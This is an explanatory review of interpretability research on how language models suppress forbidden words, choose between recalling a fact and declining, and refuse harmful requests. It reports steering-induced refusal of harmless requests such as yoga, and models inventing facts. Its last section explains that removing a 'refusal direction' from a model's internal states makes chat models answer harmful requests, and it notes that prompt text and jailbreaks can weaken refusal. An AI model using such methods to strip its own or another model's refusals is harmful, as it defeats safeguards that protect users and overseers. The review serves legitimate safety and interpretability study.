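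Beyond this, the heads have little in common. The most important one puts 57% of its attention on the forbidden word and strongly suppresses it. The twelfth most important puts only 0.04% there, and a head outside the 35 attends to the word more and suppresses it more. The researchers could not fully explain how even one head finds the word to attend to. The top heads attend to the forbidden word more when it is also the right answer, so they seem to respond to the model's own prediction as well as to the ban. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small does something similar without any ban, called copy suppression, and Llama 2 may be using the same kind of mechanism to follow the ban.

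One head attends to "California" even when the forbidden word is "floor". With "floor" forbidden, the model completed the sentence about the bridge with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the prompt also described the assistant as coming from California, this fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the normal outputs of the top three heads brought "California" back to 59.9%, and restoring four feed-forward layers as well brought it to 94.3%, so the parts that carry out the ban had suppressed a word that wasn't forbidden. The 13-billion-parameter model made the same kind of mistake. The researchers found no example for the largest model, but they hadn't examined its heads as closely.

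### How likely the word was in the first place

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) examined when such bans fail. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer. They included idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, common-sense questions and surreal invented sentences. To check that each answer was the natural one, Rana required another language model to produce it without having seen it. Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use the answer word, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt with the ban, or 40,000 in all.

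Rana's main measure is semantic pressure, the probability that the model would have given the word if nobody had forbidden it:

P0 = P(v_1) × P(end | v_1) + P(v_2) × P(end | v_2) + …

v_1, v_2 and so on are the ways to write the word, with or without capitals or a leading space. P(v) is the probability that the answer starts with spelling v, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word stops there, so that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". If the answer starts with "Paris" 80% of the time and "PARIS" 5% of the time, and the word stops there in 99% of those cases, the pressure is 0.84.

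The ban failed far more often when the pressure was high:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

In the last group, the model would have used the word more than 80% of the time without the ban, so the ban prevented roughly half of the violations. Pressure predicts these averages well, but individual prompts vary widely.

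Rana had the model always pick the most likely token, then sorted the prompts into successes, where the answer avoided the banned word, and failures, where it still contained it. In the high-pressure group, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in the 465 successes but by only 0.19 in the 438 failures. This left the word with almost no probability in the successes, while it was usually still the clear favourite in the failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a word usually needs a high probability to be the model's first choice. Without the ban, however, the word's probability had been almost the same in both groups.

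### What the last layers do

With or without a ban, the logit lens shows the forbidden word's probability staying near zero for most of the network and rising only in the last six of the 28 layers. In high-pressure failures, it keeps rising to the end. In the successes, it peaks around the third-to-last layer and then falls, so the model begins to promote the word and then demotes it.

Direct logit attribution shows what the last layer adds to the word's score under the ban, again for high-pressure prompts:

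| | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| The ban works | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| The ban fails | −0.8 | +12.4 |

Attention lowers the forbidden word's logit and the feed-forward layer raises it, in successes and failures alike. Attention's contribution differs by only 0.4 logits between the two groups, whereas the feed-forward layer's differs by 2.8. Without the ban, each contributes nearly the same amount in both groups. Successful avoidance at this layer of the model therefore seems to come largely from the feed-forward layer promoting the word less, rather than from attention suppressing it more.

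These are raw scores, so some of the 9.7 may be a shift common to every token. Rana also tracked only the forbidden word, so the results can't show whether Qwen raises a substitute at the same time. The runner-up answers in Llama 2 suggest that a model can avoid a word without raising a substitute.

Activation patching shows roughly how late the ban takes effect. On 250 prompts, half of them failures, Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the one from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. In the successes, replacing it after the third-to-last layer raised the word's probability by at most 0.07. Replacing it one layer later raised the probability by 0.24, and after the last layer by 0.38, which is the total effect of the ban because replacing the final vector reproduces the output without it. The small increase at the third-to-last layer shows that even if the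 vector at that position contains no trace of the ban until two layers before the end, those two layers can still remove most of the word's probability, since their attention heads can read from the instruction earlier in the prompt. No single layer's attention is responsible, because replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

### Does naming a word make it more likely?

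People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. If language models work the same way, telling a model not to say a word could make it more likely to say it.

In Qwen, the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in about one prompt in six, including 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. This typically happened with words the model was unlikely to produce without the ban. Among the 1,004 prompts with the lowest pressure, the ban failed on only 62, but in those it had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since a word at 1% has far more room to rise than to fall, and the reverse is true at 99%. But a rise of 0.41 is too large to dismiss, and the most likely cause is that the ban mentions the word.

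Most failures are better described as cases where the ban suppressed the word too weakly or not at all than as cases where it backfired. The patching experiment seems to suggest that the ban mostly backfired, because removing its effect in the failures *lowered* the word's probability by up to 0.15. But Rana tested equal numbers of failures from each level of pressure, whereas 70% of all failures were at high pressure, where the ban did lower the word's probability somewhat.

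How much the model attends to the forbidden word doesn't distinguish failures from successes. The model attends more to that word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of cases where the ban works. In the first version of the paper, Rana counted only the failures and treated the pattern as a sign that the mention had primed the word. Rana has since added the count for successes, corrected several other errors and rerun all the experiments.

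*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reported a more general rebound in nine open models. The researchers wrote "do not mention" and a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of filler text, and measured how likely the word was to come next. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler. However, both prompts name the word, so this comparison mainly shows that the effect of the mention fades with distance. The other comparison removes the whole instruction, so it can't separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of forbidding it. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, were not trained to follow instructions and tend to repeat recent words anyway. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed hardly any rebound.

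In a more useful experiment, they switched off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. About 27% of the heads had made the forbidden word more likely, and 30% had made it less likely. Some 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that lowered the word's probability most were around layers 8 to 13 of 32, and those that raised it most were around layers 12 to 17. Both groups are much earlier than the late layers that matter in Qwen. The two results may be compatible, because switching off a head also removes its indirect effects. Heads in the middle of a model could carry the signal that later layers act on, but neither study traces that path.

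*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* compares prompts that ask for a concept, forbid it or leave it out. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes generally found the concept most easily when the prompt asked for it, less easily when the prompt forbade it, and much less easily when the prompt left it out. In the model's responses, however, the concept's name appeared least often when the prompt forbade it. It appeared in none of those responses, compared with 10.0% when the prompt left it out and 48.3% when the prompt asked for it. The zero may partly reflect the researchers' decision to exclude responses that broke the ban from their analyses of forbidden concepts.

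Banning a concept did make responses slightly closer in meaning to it than responses to prompts that left it out, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

One of the study's controls counts against a general white-bear effect, in which banning a concept makes the model dwell on it. On average, the model attended to words for a concept almost equally whether the prompt banned that concept or something unrelated, such as flowers (p = 0.55). But this comparison appears to rest on only seven pairs, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and a few individual attention heads did react more strongly when the ban matched the concept.

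*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments, first published in 2025, in which Anthropic gave Claude models a close version of the white-bear instruction. The models were told to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Anthropic then measured how strongly the models' internal vectors pointed in that word's direction. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it more strongly than they represented words the prompt never mentioned, even when told not to think about it, but the mention alone could explain that difference.

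In the Claude 3 models, the word was still present in the final layer, where it could affect the output, but in Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded to the normal level by that layer. The newer model might be suppressing the word, or its prediction of the next word in the sentence might be so strong that it masks everything else.

### Three ways to keep a word out

A prompt is only one way to forbid a word. In the Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues compared it with blocking tokens during generation and with steering the model away from features for the forbidden words. They also asked people to guess the target word from the resulting descriptions. The first column of figures below is for Gemma 3 4B alone, while the second combines the models tested:

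| Method | Valid descriptions | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | not tested |
| Listing the words in the prompt | 91.2% | 23% |
| Blocking tokens | 96.4% to 98.5% | 38% |
| Steering | 55.7% | 31% |

Blocking suppresses a token directly by setting its logit to minus infinity. The simpler version blocks a fixed list of tokens before the model starts writing, on average 469 of Gemma's 262,145 for each card. This can block too much. One card forbids the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", and because "per" and "la" are the ordinary words for "for" and "the", the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions. The other version lets the model finish each word, compares its stem with the forbidden ones, and goes back to try again if they match.

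Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking forces a model to find a less obvious but more precise paraphrase, whereas a model that has read the list becomes cautious and vague. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The percentages fit 15 correct guesses out of 64 for prompting, 24 out of 63 for blocking and 9 out of 29 for steering. If prompting and blocking were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

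Breaking the rules also makes the game easier. Over 40% of the steered descriptions were invalid, many because they used forbidden words, which are on the card because they give the answer away. Blocked descriptions also gave away the target word itself more often than prompted ones. The guessing rates therefore can't show which method produces the best *valid* descriptions. All three methods left plenty of room for improvement, since people guessed 85 to 95% of the words that other people described.

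Letting a model reason before it answers also helped. With the forbidden words in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b gave valid descriptions for 97.4% of the cards when it could write out its reasoning first, and for 72.2% when it couldn't. A model that reasons can draft a description and replace it if it contains a forbidden word, so the improvement doesn't have to come from better suppression in the last layers.

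### Leaving a word out and putting one in

In at least one large comparison, models were better overall at leaving out a forbidden word than at including required ones. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 rules for a piece of writing and used a program to check each rule. When it was the only rule, models left out a forbidden word 98% of the time and included required words equally often. Across all prompts, most of which had several rules, they left out the forbidden word 90% of the time and included the required words 80% of the time.

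The most likely reason is that almost any given word is absent from almost any given essay, so a model that forgets a ban will usually comply with it by accident. Forgetting a required word usually leads to failure, and these prompts could require several at once. A refusal would also count as omitting a forbidden word but not as including a required one, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts on which they failed.

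Bans on something common are much harder for models to follow. When the only rule was to avoid a certain letter, usually a fairly frequent one, the models succeeded 47% of the time. This agrees with Rana's finding about semantic pressure, that the more likely a model was to write something, the harder it is for the model to omit it.

Vasileva also gave the models pairs of contradictory rules to see which they would break. The models didn't consistently favour bans or requirements. When a ban on a letter clashed with a requirement to include a word containing it, they included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. But when a ban on digits clashed with a rule that required numbers, they followed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement.

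### Is it better to say what to do?

Negative instructions are common. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection of prompts from software, about 31% of prompts contain at least one, although they make up only 7% of all instructions. It would be useful to know whether developers should rewrite them as positive ones.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of the rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but did about 9 percentage points worse on rules that went against it. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the second requires the model to suppress something it has already started to do. But the study didn't test the same rule in both wordings. People tend to write "do not use Y" because the model keeps using Y, so those rules would probably be harder to follow even if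 they were worded positively.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, did test the same rule in different wordings. They asked for answers of an exact length and changed only how they expressed the requirement. Averaged over 11 models, the results were:

| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
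| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

Both the best and the worst wordings are negative. Zhan and colleagues then tried longer positive sentences on nine of the models. On those models, the short positive instruction scored 54.9% and the worst "avoid" wording scored 33.8%. One longer positive instruction, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", puts the number at the end and scored 36.7%. Length and word order could therefore explain most of the drop in score that seemed to come from "avoid".

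This is good evidence that negative wording isn't harmful in itself, but little evidence about forbidden words, because all the wordings name the same number and none mentions a tempting wrong answer. To learn about forbidden words, we would need to compare "don't say Paris" with a request for a specific alternative, on the same questions. Rana proposes such rewordings but doesn't test them.

A positive instruction probably works better when there is one acceptable alternative that the user can name. The model can then make that option more likely, whereas after a ban it falls back on whatever it ranked next, which in Llama 2's case was a wrong answer. The advantage should be greatest when the forbidden word is the obvious one, because those bans fail most often. But many bans have no positive equivalent. A Taboo player who wants a description that avoids five particular words can't say which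 words it should contain instead without writing the description.

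## How does a model choose between recalling a fact and declining to answer?

When Llama 2 followed the ban on "California", it had to lower the score of an answer it had already recalled. Recalling an answer takes much less suppression, and perhaps none. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Italy" scores highest because the subject ("Colosseum") and the relation ("in the country of") both raise its score.

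### Adding up partial votes

Early feed-forward layers gather facts about the Colosseum at the position of its name, before the model has read which fact the sentence asks for. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied what happens next, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found four kinds of parts that raise the right answer at the last position:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise things associated with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy".
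- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- Feed-forward layers raise many countries as well.

With made-up numbers, the votes might look like this:

| | Italy | Rome | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from "Colosseum" | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes from "country" | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

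"Italy" leads in neither row but has the highest total, and no score goes down. If these were the only four options, "Italy" would have a probability of 79%. The votes from "Colosseum" alone would favour "Rome" (71%), and those from "country" alone would favour "France" (45%).

Subject heads can promote words that don't answer the question. When the question is which country Michael Jordan is from, for example, a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". The model doesn't have to suppress that word, because the relation adds nothing to its score. An earlier paper, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), had proposed a simpler process in which the model extracts only the requested fact.

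Selection can therefore be enough for recall, though models may also suppress some wrong answers. Chughtai and colleagues' definition of an additive mechanism covers only parts that raise the right answer, so it would leave out parts that only lower wrong ones, and Pythia models do have suppression neurons in their last layers. Chughtai and colleagues also point out that the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" doesn't measure what makes the model produce a name in the first place.

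### When the prompt contradicts memory

When a prompt gives the wrong capital for a country, that capital competes with the one the model learned in training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identifies one attention head that promotes the memorised capital and another that promotes the one in the prompt. Multiplying the first head's output by −0.7 switched 86% of the memorised answers to the prompt's answer. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's effect, so the head makes the memorised capital less likely instead of more likely. The experiment therefore shows that this head strongly affects whether the model gives the memorised answer, but it doesn't show that the model normally settles the conflict by suppressing that answer.

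*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) calls the two groups memory heads and context heads and finds them in the middle to late layers. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes competition between recalling a fact and repeating a false statement from the prompt.

The two groups of heads are not sharply distinct. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), half of the heads that were the strongest context heads when a prompt only substituted a wrong answer acted as memory heads when the prompt presented the wrong answer coherently. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, most heads contributed moderately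 both to recalling answers and to suppressing those already given.

Some attention heads do lower the logit of the losing answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* identifies heads whose removal consistently raises the logit of the memorised answer, so these heads must lower it in the intact model, either directly or through their effect on later components.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, traced one such indirect route in models that accept both text and images. They gave the models a false statement about a building, for example, then asked about the building by name. When they stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the models shifted towards the memorised answer. Restoring the usual outputs of the feed-forward layers at those tokens undid most of that shift. Attention to the false statement therefore seems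 to suppress the memorised answer by blocking those layers from recalling it.

The score was the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so the restored layers could instead have been promoting the false answer. However, removing these layers altogether made relatively little difference for entities named in text, as we would expect if the layers were already contributing almost nothing.

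The suppression comes too late when the models are given a photo of a building instead of its name. They take longer to identify a building from a photo, and by then the feed-forward layers have made most of their contribution. Gemma 3 12B gave the memorised country for 2% of the buildings named in text and 83% of those shown in a photo. The larger Gemma 3 27B had almost no gap between text and photos.

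A passage can interfere with recall even when it doesn't contain a competing answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models stopped giving the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases after reading context, whether or not the context was relevant.

### A refusal that is on by default

If a model has no fact to recall, the relation in the prompt still promotes possible answers, and the model outputs one. Without the usual chat format, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, the same question produced an apology and a statement that the model couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

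*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces this difference to a group of "can't answer" features. (Refusing a harmful request is a separate matter, since the model may well have the answer.) The proposed chain is as follows:

1. The chat format itself activates the "can't answer" features, which favour an apology. They appear to be on by default for any question.
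2. "Unknown name" features strengthen them. These also seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something turns them off.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the features in steps 1 and 2.
4. With the refusal out of the way, the model answers "Basketball".

For Batkin, step 3 doesn't happen. Features for sports still push the model to name one, but the apology outvotes them.

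Claude therefore needs a positive signal before it answers, and that signal suppresses the refusal but doesn't supply the answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

Claude can also answer when it should decline. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, while none were active for Batson. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made Claude decline the Karpathy question too. Recognising the name seems to have been enough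 to suppress the refusal, even though Claude couldn't recall a paper. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper in the right field was a reasonable guess.

Anthropic's researchers describe this as only a partial explanation. They studied a handful of prompts and often had to change the activity of features much more than the prompts did. Activating the "unknown name" features also failed to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

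### Known and unknown names before chat training

An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), found related features in the open Gemma 2 models before any chat training. It tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Sparse autoencoders revealed one feature that fires mostly on known entities of all four types and another that fires mostly on unknown ones. For example, the film title "12 Angry Men" activates the first feature, and "20 Angry Men" activates the second.

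They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these features. Adding the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along that feature's direction made it decline far fewer. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing signal. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

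The features also affect recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts from the entity's name, and they attend to it more when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention, even for known entities. Strong steering with this feature can therefore both make the model more likely to decline and block the information it would use to answer.

### Does the model normally use these features?

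Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Steering again raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined, from 33% to 79%. But this method pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary questions. When they set it to a value near the top of its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

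They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied each feature's value from one question to the other. If the unknown-entity feature controlled the decision, copying its value from an unknown entity to a known one should make the model decline equally often for both. Copying it produced only 12% of the difference in how often the model declined, and copying the known-entity feature produced 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

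The result for recall was similar. Gemma's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole internal state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of the gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it.

These results are evidence against the two features being the main switch, but not against some kind of licence. Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the average difference between a model's internal states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from unknown to known entities reproduced 89% of the difference in declining, but copying it from known to unknown entities removed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. Several parts of the model probably carry information about whether an entity is known, and some may compensate when others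 lose it. That could also explain why editing all the weights had a large effect in the earlier study, while changing one feature at one position had little.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting and steering in four models. A simple classifier perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, but steering the models along the direction that separates them barely affected refusal and made fabrication worse. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name and overwhelms the weaker warning signal. A different direction controlled refusal but detected invented entities poorly.

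### Models that answer unless something stops them

Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, seems instead to answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 784 questions, of which it answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. Every question it declined was about the period after its training data ended, and nearly all the refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff". It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Oscar for best actor.

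Kazei then pushed the model's internal state away from refusing, just before the model began to reply. At the strongest setting, 77% of the refusals tested became wrong answers, so the model had mostly been refusing where it would otherwise have guessed. Of the answers that had been right, 93% stayed right. A search for a feature that marks made-up answers found none, which fits a model that tries to answer by default and merely lacks the fact. However, the sparse autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal states, so the search could have missed one.

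Kazei suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage determines whether a model answers or declines by default. Llama 3's developers, for example, trained it to decline questions that it had confidently answered wrongly. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because the Llama model declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. But a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model declines by default, because a model that answers by default would decline just as often if its warning signal were sensitive enough. Removing the signals for and against answering would be a better test.

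In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines, using ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with text that lacked the necessary information. They compared the highest logit among tokens that open a refusal with the highest among all other tokens. On 27% of the unanswerable questions, the models leaned towards answering. The parts that favour declining were generally in later layers than those that favour answering, and were often too weak to override them.

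That pattern resembles answering by default with a late correction, but other results complicate this interpretation. The models also leaned towards declining on 32% of the answerable questions. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts they had classified as favouring answering, the models switched from declining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). They had classified parts by how much their contributions differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, so these parts may do more to distinguish the two kinds of question than to promote an answer.

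### What each design gets wrong

If a model answers only when a signal permits it to, it is most likely to invent something when it recognises the subject but can't recall the particular fact, as with Karpathy. Familiarity is a fairly general signal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) separated known from invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians in every Bielik model it tested.

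Errors about familiar subjects are also hard to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examines made-up answers that draw on what a model associates with the subject. After training on 1,000 questions that prompt such answers, each paired with a refusal, a model declined only 33% of new questions of this kind. According to the paper, the internal states behind these errors vary too much from one subject to another for the model to learn a common pattern.

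A model that answers by default will invent an answer when it doesn't know one and nothing triggers a refusal. A question about a recent year contains an obvious cue to decline, but a question about the 1968 Oscars looks like thousands of others that the model can answer. The model should therefore make mistakes on both obscure and familiar subjects.

If a model declines by default and answers only when its associations with a name permit it, it should handle invented names more easily, because they have no such associations. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14 to 20% of invented names, compared with about 5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The lower rate would be consistent with declining by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, but a model that answers by default could achieve the same rate if it were better at detecting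 unfamiliar names.

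## Does refusal block a harmful answer or choose a different one?

A model that refuses a harmful request often has an answer it doesn't give, unlike a model that can't recall which sport Michael Batkin plays. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that simple probes could often read refused information from chat models' internal states. Training therefore seems to limit what these models express more than what they represent.

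Refusal could keep that information out of the reply by blocking it, or by favouring an apology that outscores it.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the internal vectors for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

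r = (average vector on harmful requests) − (average vector on harmless requests)

They took these vectors from the chat-format tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Each combination of layer and token position gave one candidate for r. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

They tested r on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed r by setting every internal vector's component along it to zero, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. (*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports a drop from 94% to 6% on 64 such prompts.) When they added r at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

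The yoga reply suggests that the model selects refusal as a response. A list of yoga's benefits contains nothing harmful to block. If r had only blocked the expected answer, we would expect the model's next-best reply, perhaps vaguer remarks about exercise. Instead, Gemma wrote a complete refusal with an invented reason. Adding r seems to set the model to refuse, and the rest of the computation then produces the content of the refusal.

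Neither result shows that the model suppresses harmful content. If a harmful answer appears once r is removed, r may have been blocking that answer, or it may have been supporting a refusal that outscored the answer. The five-token example has the same ambiguity. Log-odds don't distinguish these possibilities either, because they only compare refusing with not refusing. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, removing the direction at a single layer moved the average log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −4.1, or from about 140 to 1 in favour to 58 to 1 against.

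Arditi and colleagues also chose r because it had both effects, so finding them in r is unsurprising. The more striking result is that all 13 models had such a direction and that it worked on new prompts.

With r removed, these models answer harmful requests, so they seem to answer by default unless a signal stops them. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to do the opposite with unfamiliar names, declining unless a signal permitted an answer.

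### One direction or many?

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by averaging. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation instead. They looked for directions that made a model refuse when added. Removing these directions had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in which none has a negative weight. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

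The directions in a cone might still all belong to a single mechanism. Removing one direction weakened another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that hardly affected each other's strength at any layer. They found several that still controlled refusal, and removing more of them together made Gemma 2 2B refuse less.

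They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. That may be too strong, because they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced with the original refusal direction. As with other steering results, the model also may not normally use the directions they found. But they did find that text added to a prompt could weaken one of the new directions, so it can be influenced without editing the model's internal state.

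Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of refusals in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed one direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some sets asked for help with crimes or hate speech, while others were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

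Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues chose test prompts so that Gemma initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding the direction from requests that treat the model as a person raised these rates to 100% and 97%, and adding the direction from hate speech requests raised both to 100%. Any two directions would look alike at strengths where the model refuses nearly everything, but weaker steering also showed a broadly similar trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

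The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. One led the model to stress that it isn't human, another to reply tersely that it didn't understand, and others to give moral judgements or safety warnings. This looks like selection among responses, with a shared decision to decline and a separate choice of how to do so. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly describes refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety as sharing a commitment to refuse that later takes a form specific to each type.

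Removing directions gave less uniform results. On a mixed set of harmful prompts that Gemma had refused, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together stopped 81%. This may be because any one of several signals can start a refusal, so removing one leaves the others in place. Removing the direction computed from general safety prompts stopped only 2% of these refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result. Joad and colleagues report that removing the same direction nearly ended refusals on safety prompts alone, so the choice of test prompts may explain much of the difference.

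Refusal is also harder to control in models that write out their reasoning before they reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that in four open models, the reasoning text affects whether the model refuses. Removing a refusal direction still made these models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and damaged their other abilities more.

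### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Since Arditi and colleagues computed r from harmful and harmless requests, it might represent harm, refusal or a mix of both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal vectors grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept had a vector similar to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's closing tokens, the vectors grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same request's vector was similar to those of other accepted requests. A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

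Grouping the vectors doesn't show what they do, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it. To tell the two apart, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

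The change to "Certainly" is convincing evidence, because a vector that only pushed the model to refuse would not produce it. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction could have favoured that word even if it also changed how the model represented the request.

If harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, the model first detects harm and then selects refusal as its response. A longer post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* adds that harmfulness directions vary more across kinds of risk than refusal directions do. That would fit a model with several harm detectors that all lead to the same response. The link between detection and response can fail, as it seems to in some jailbreaks, and *HARC* (2026) proposes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions.

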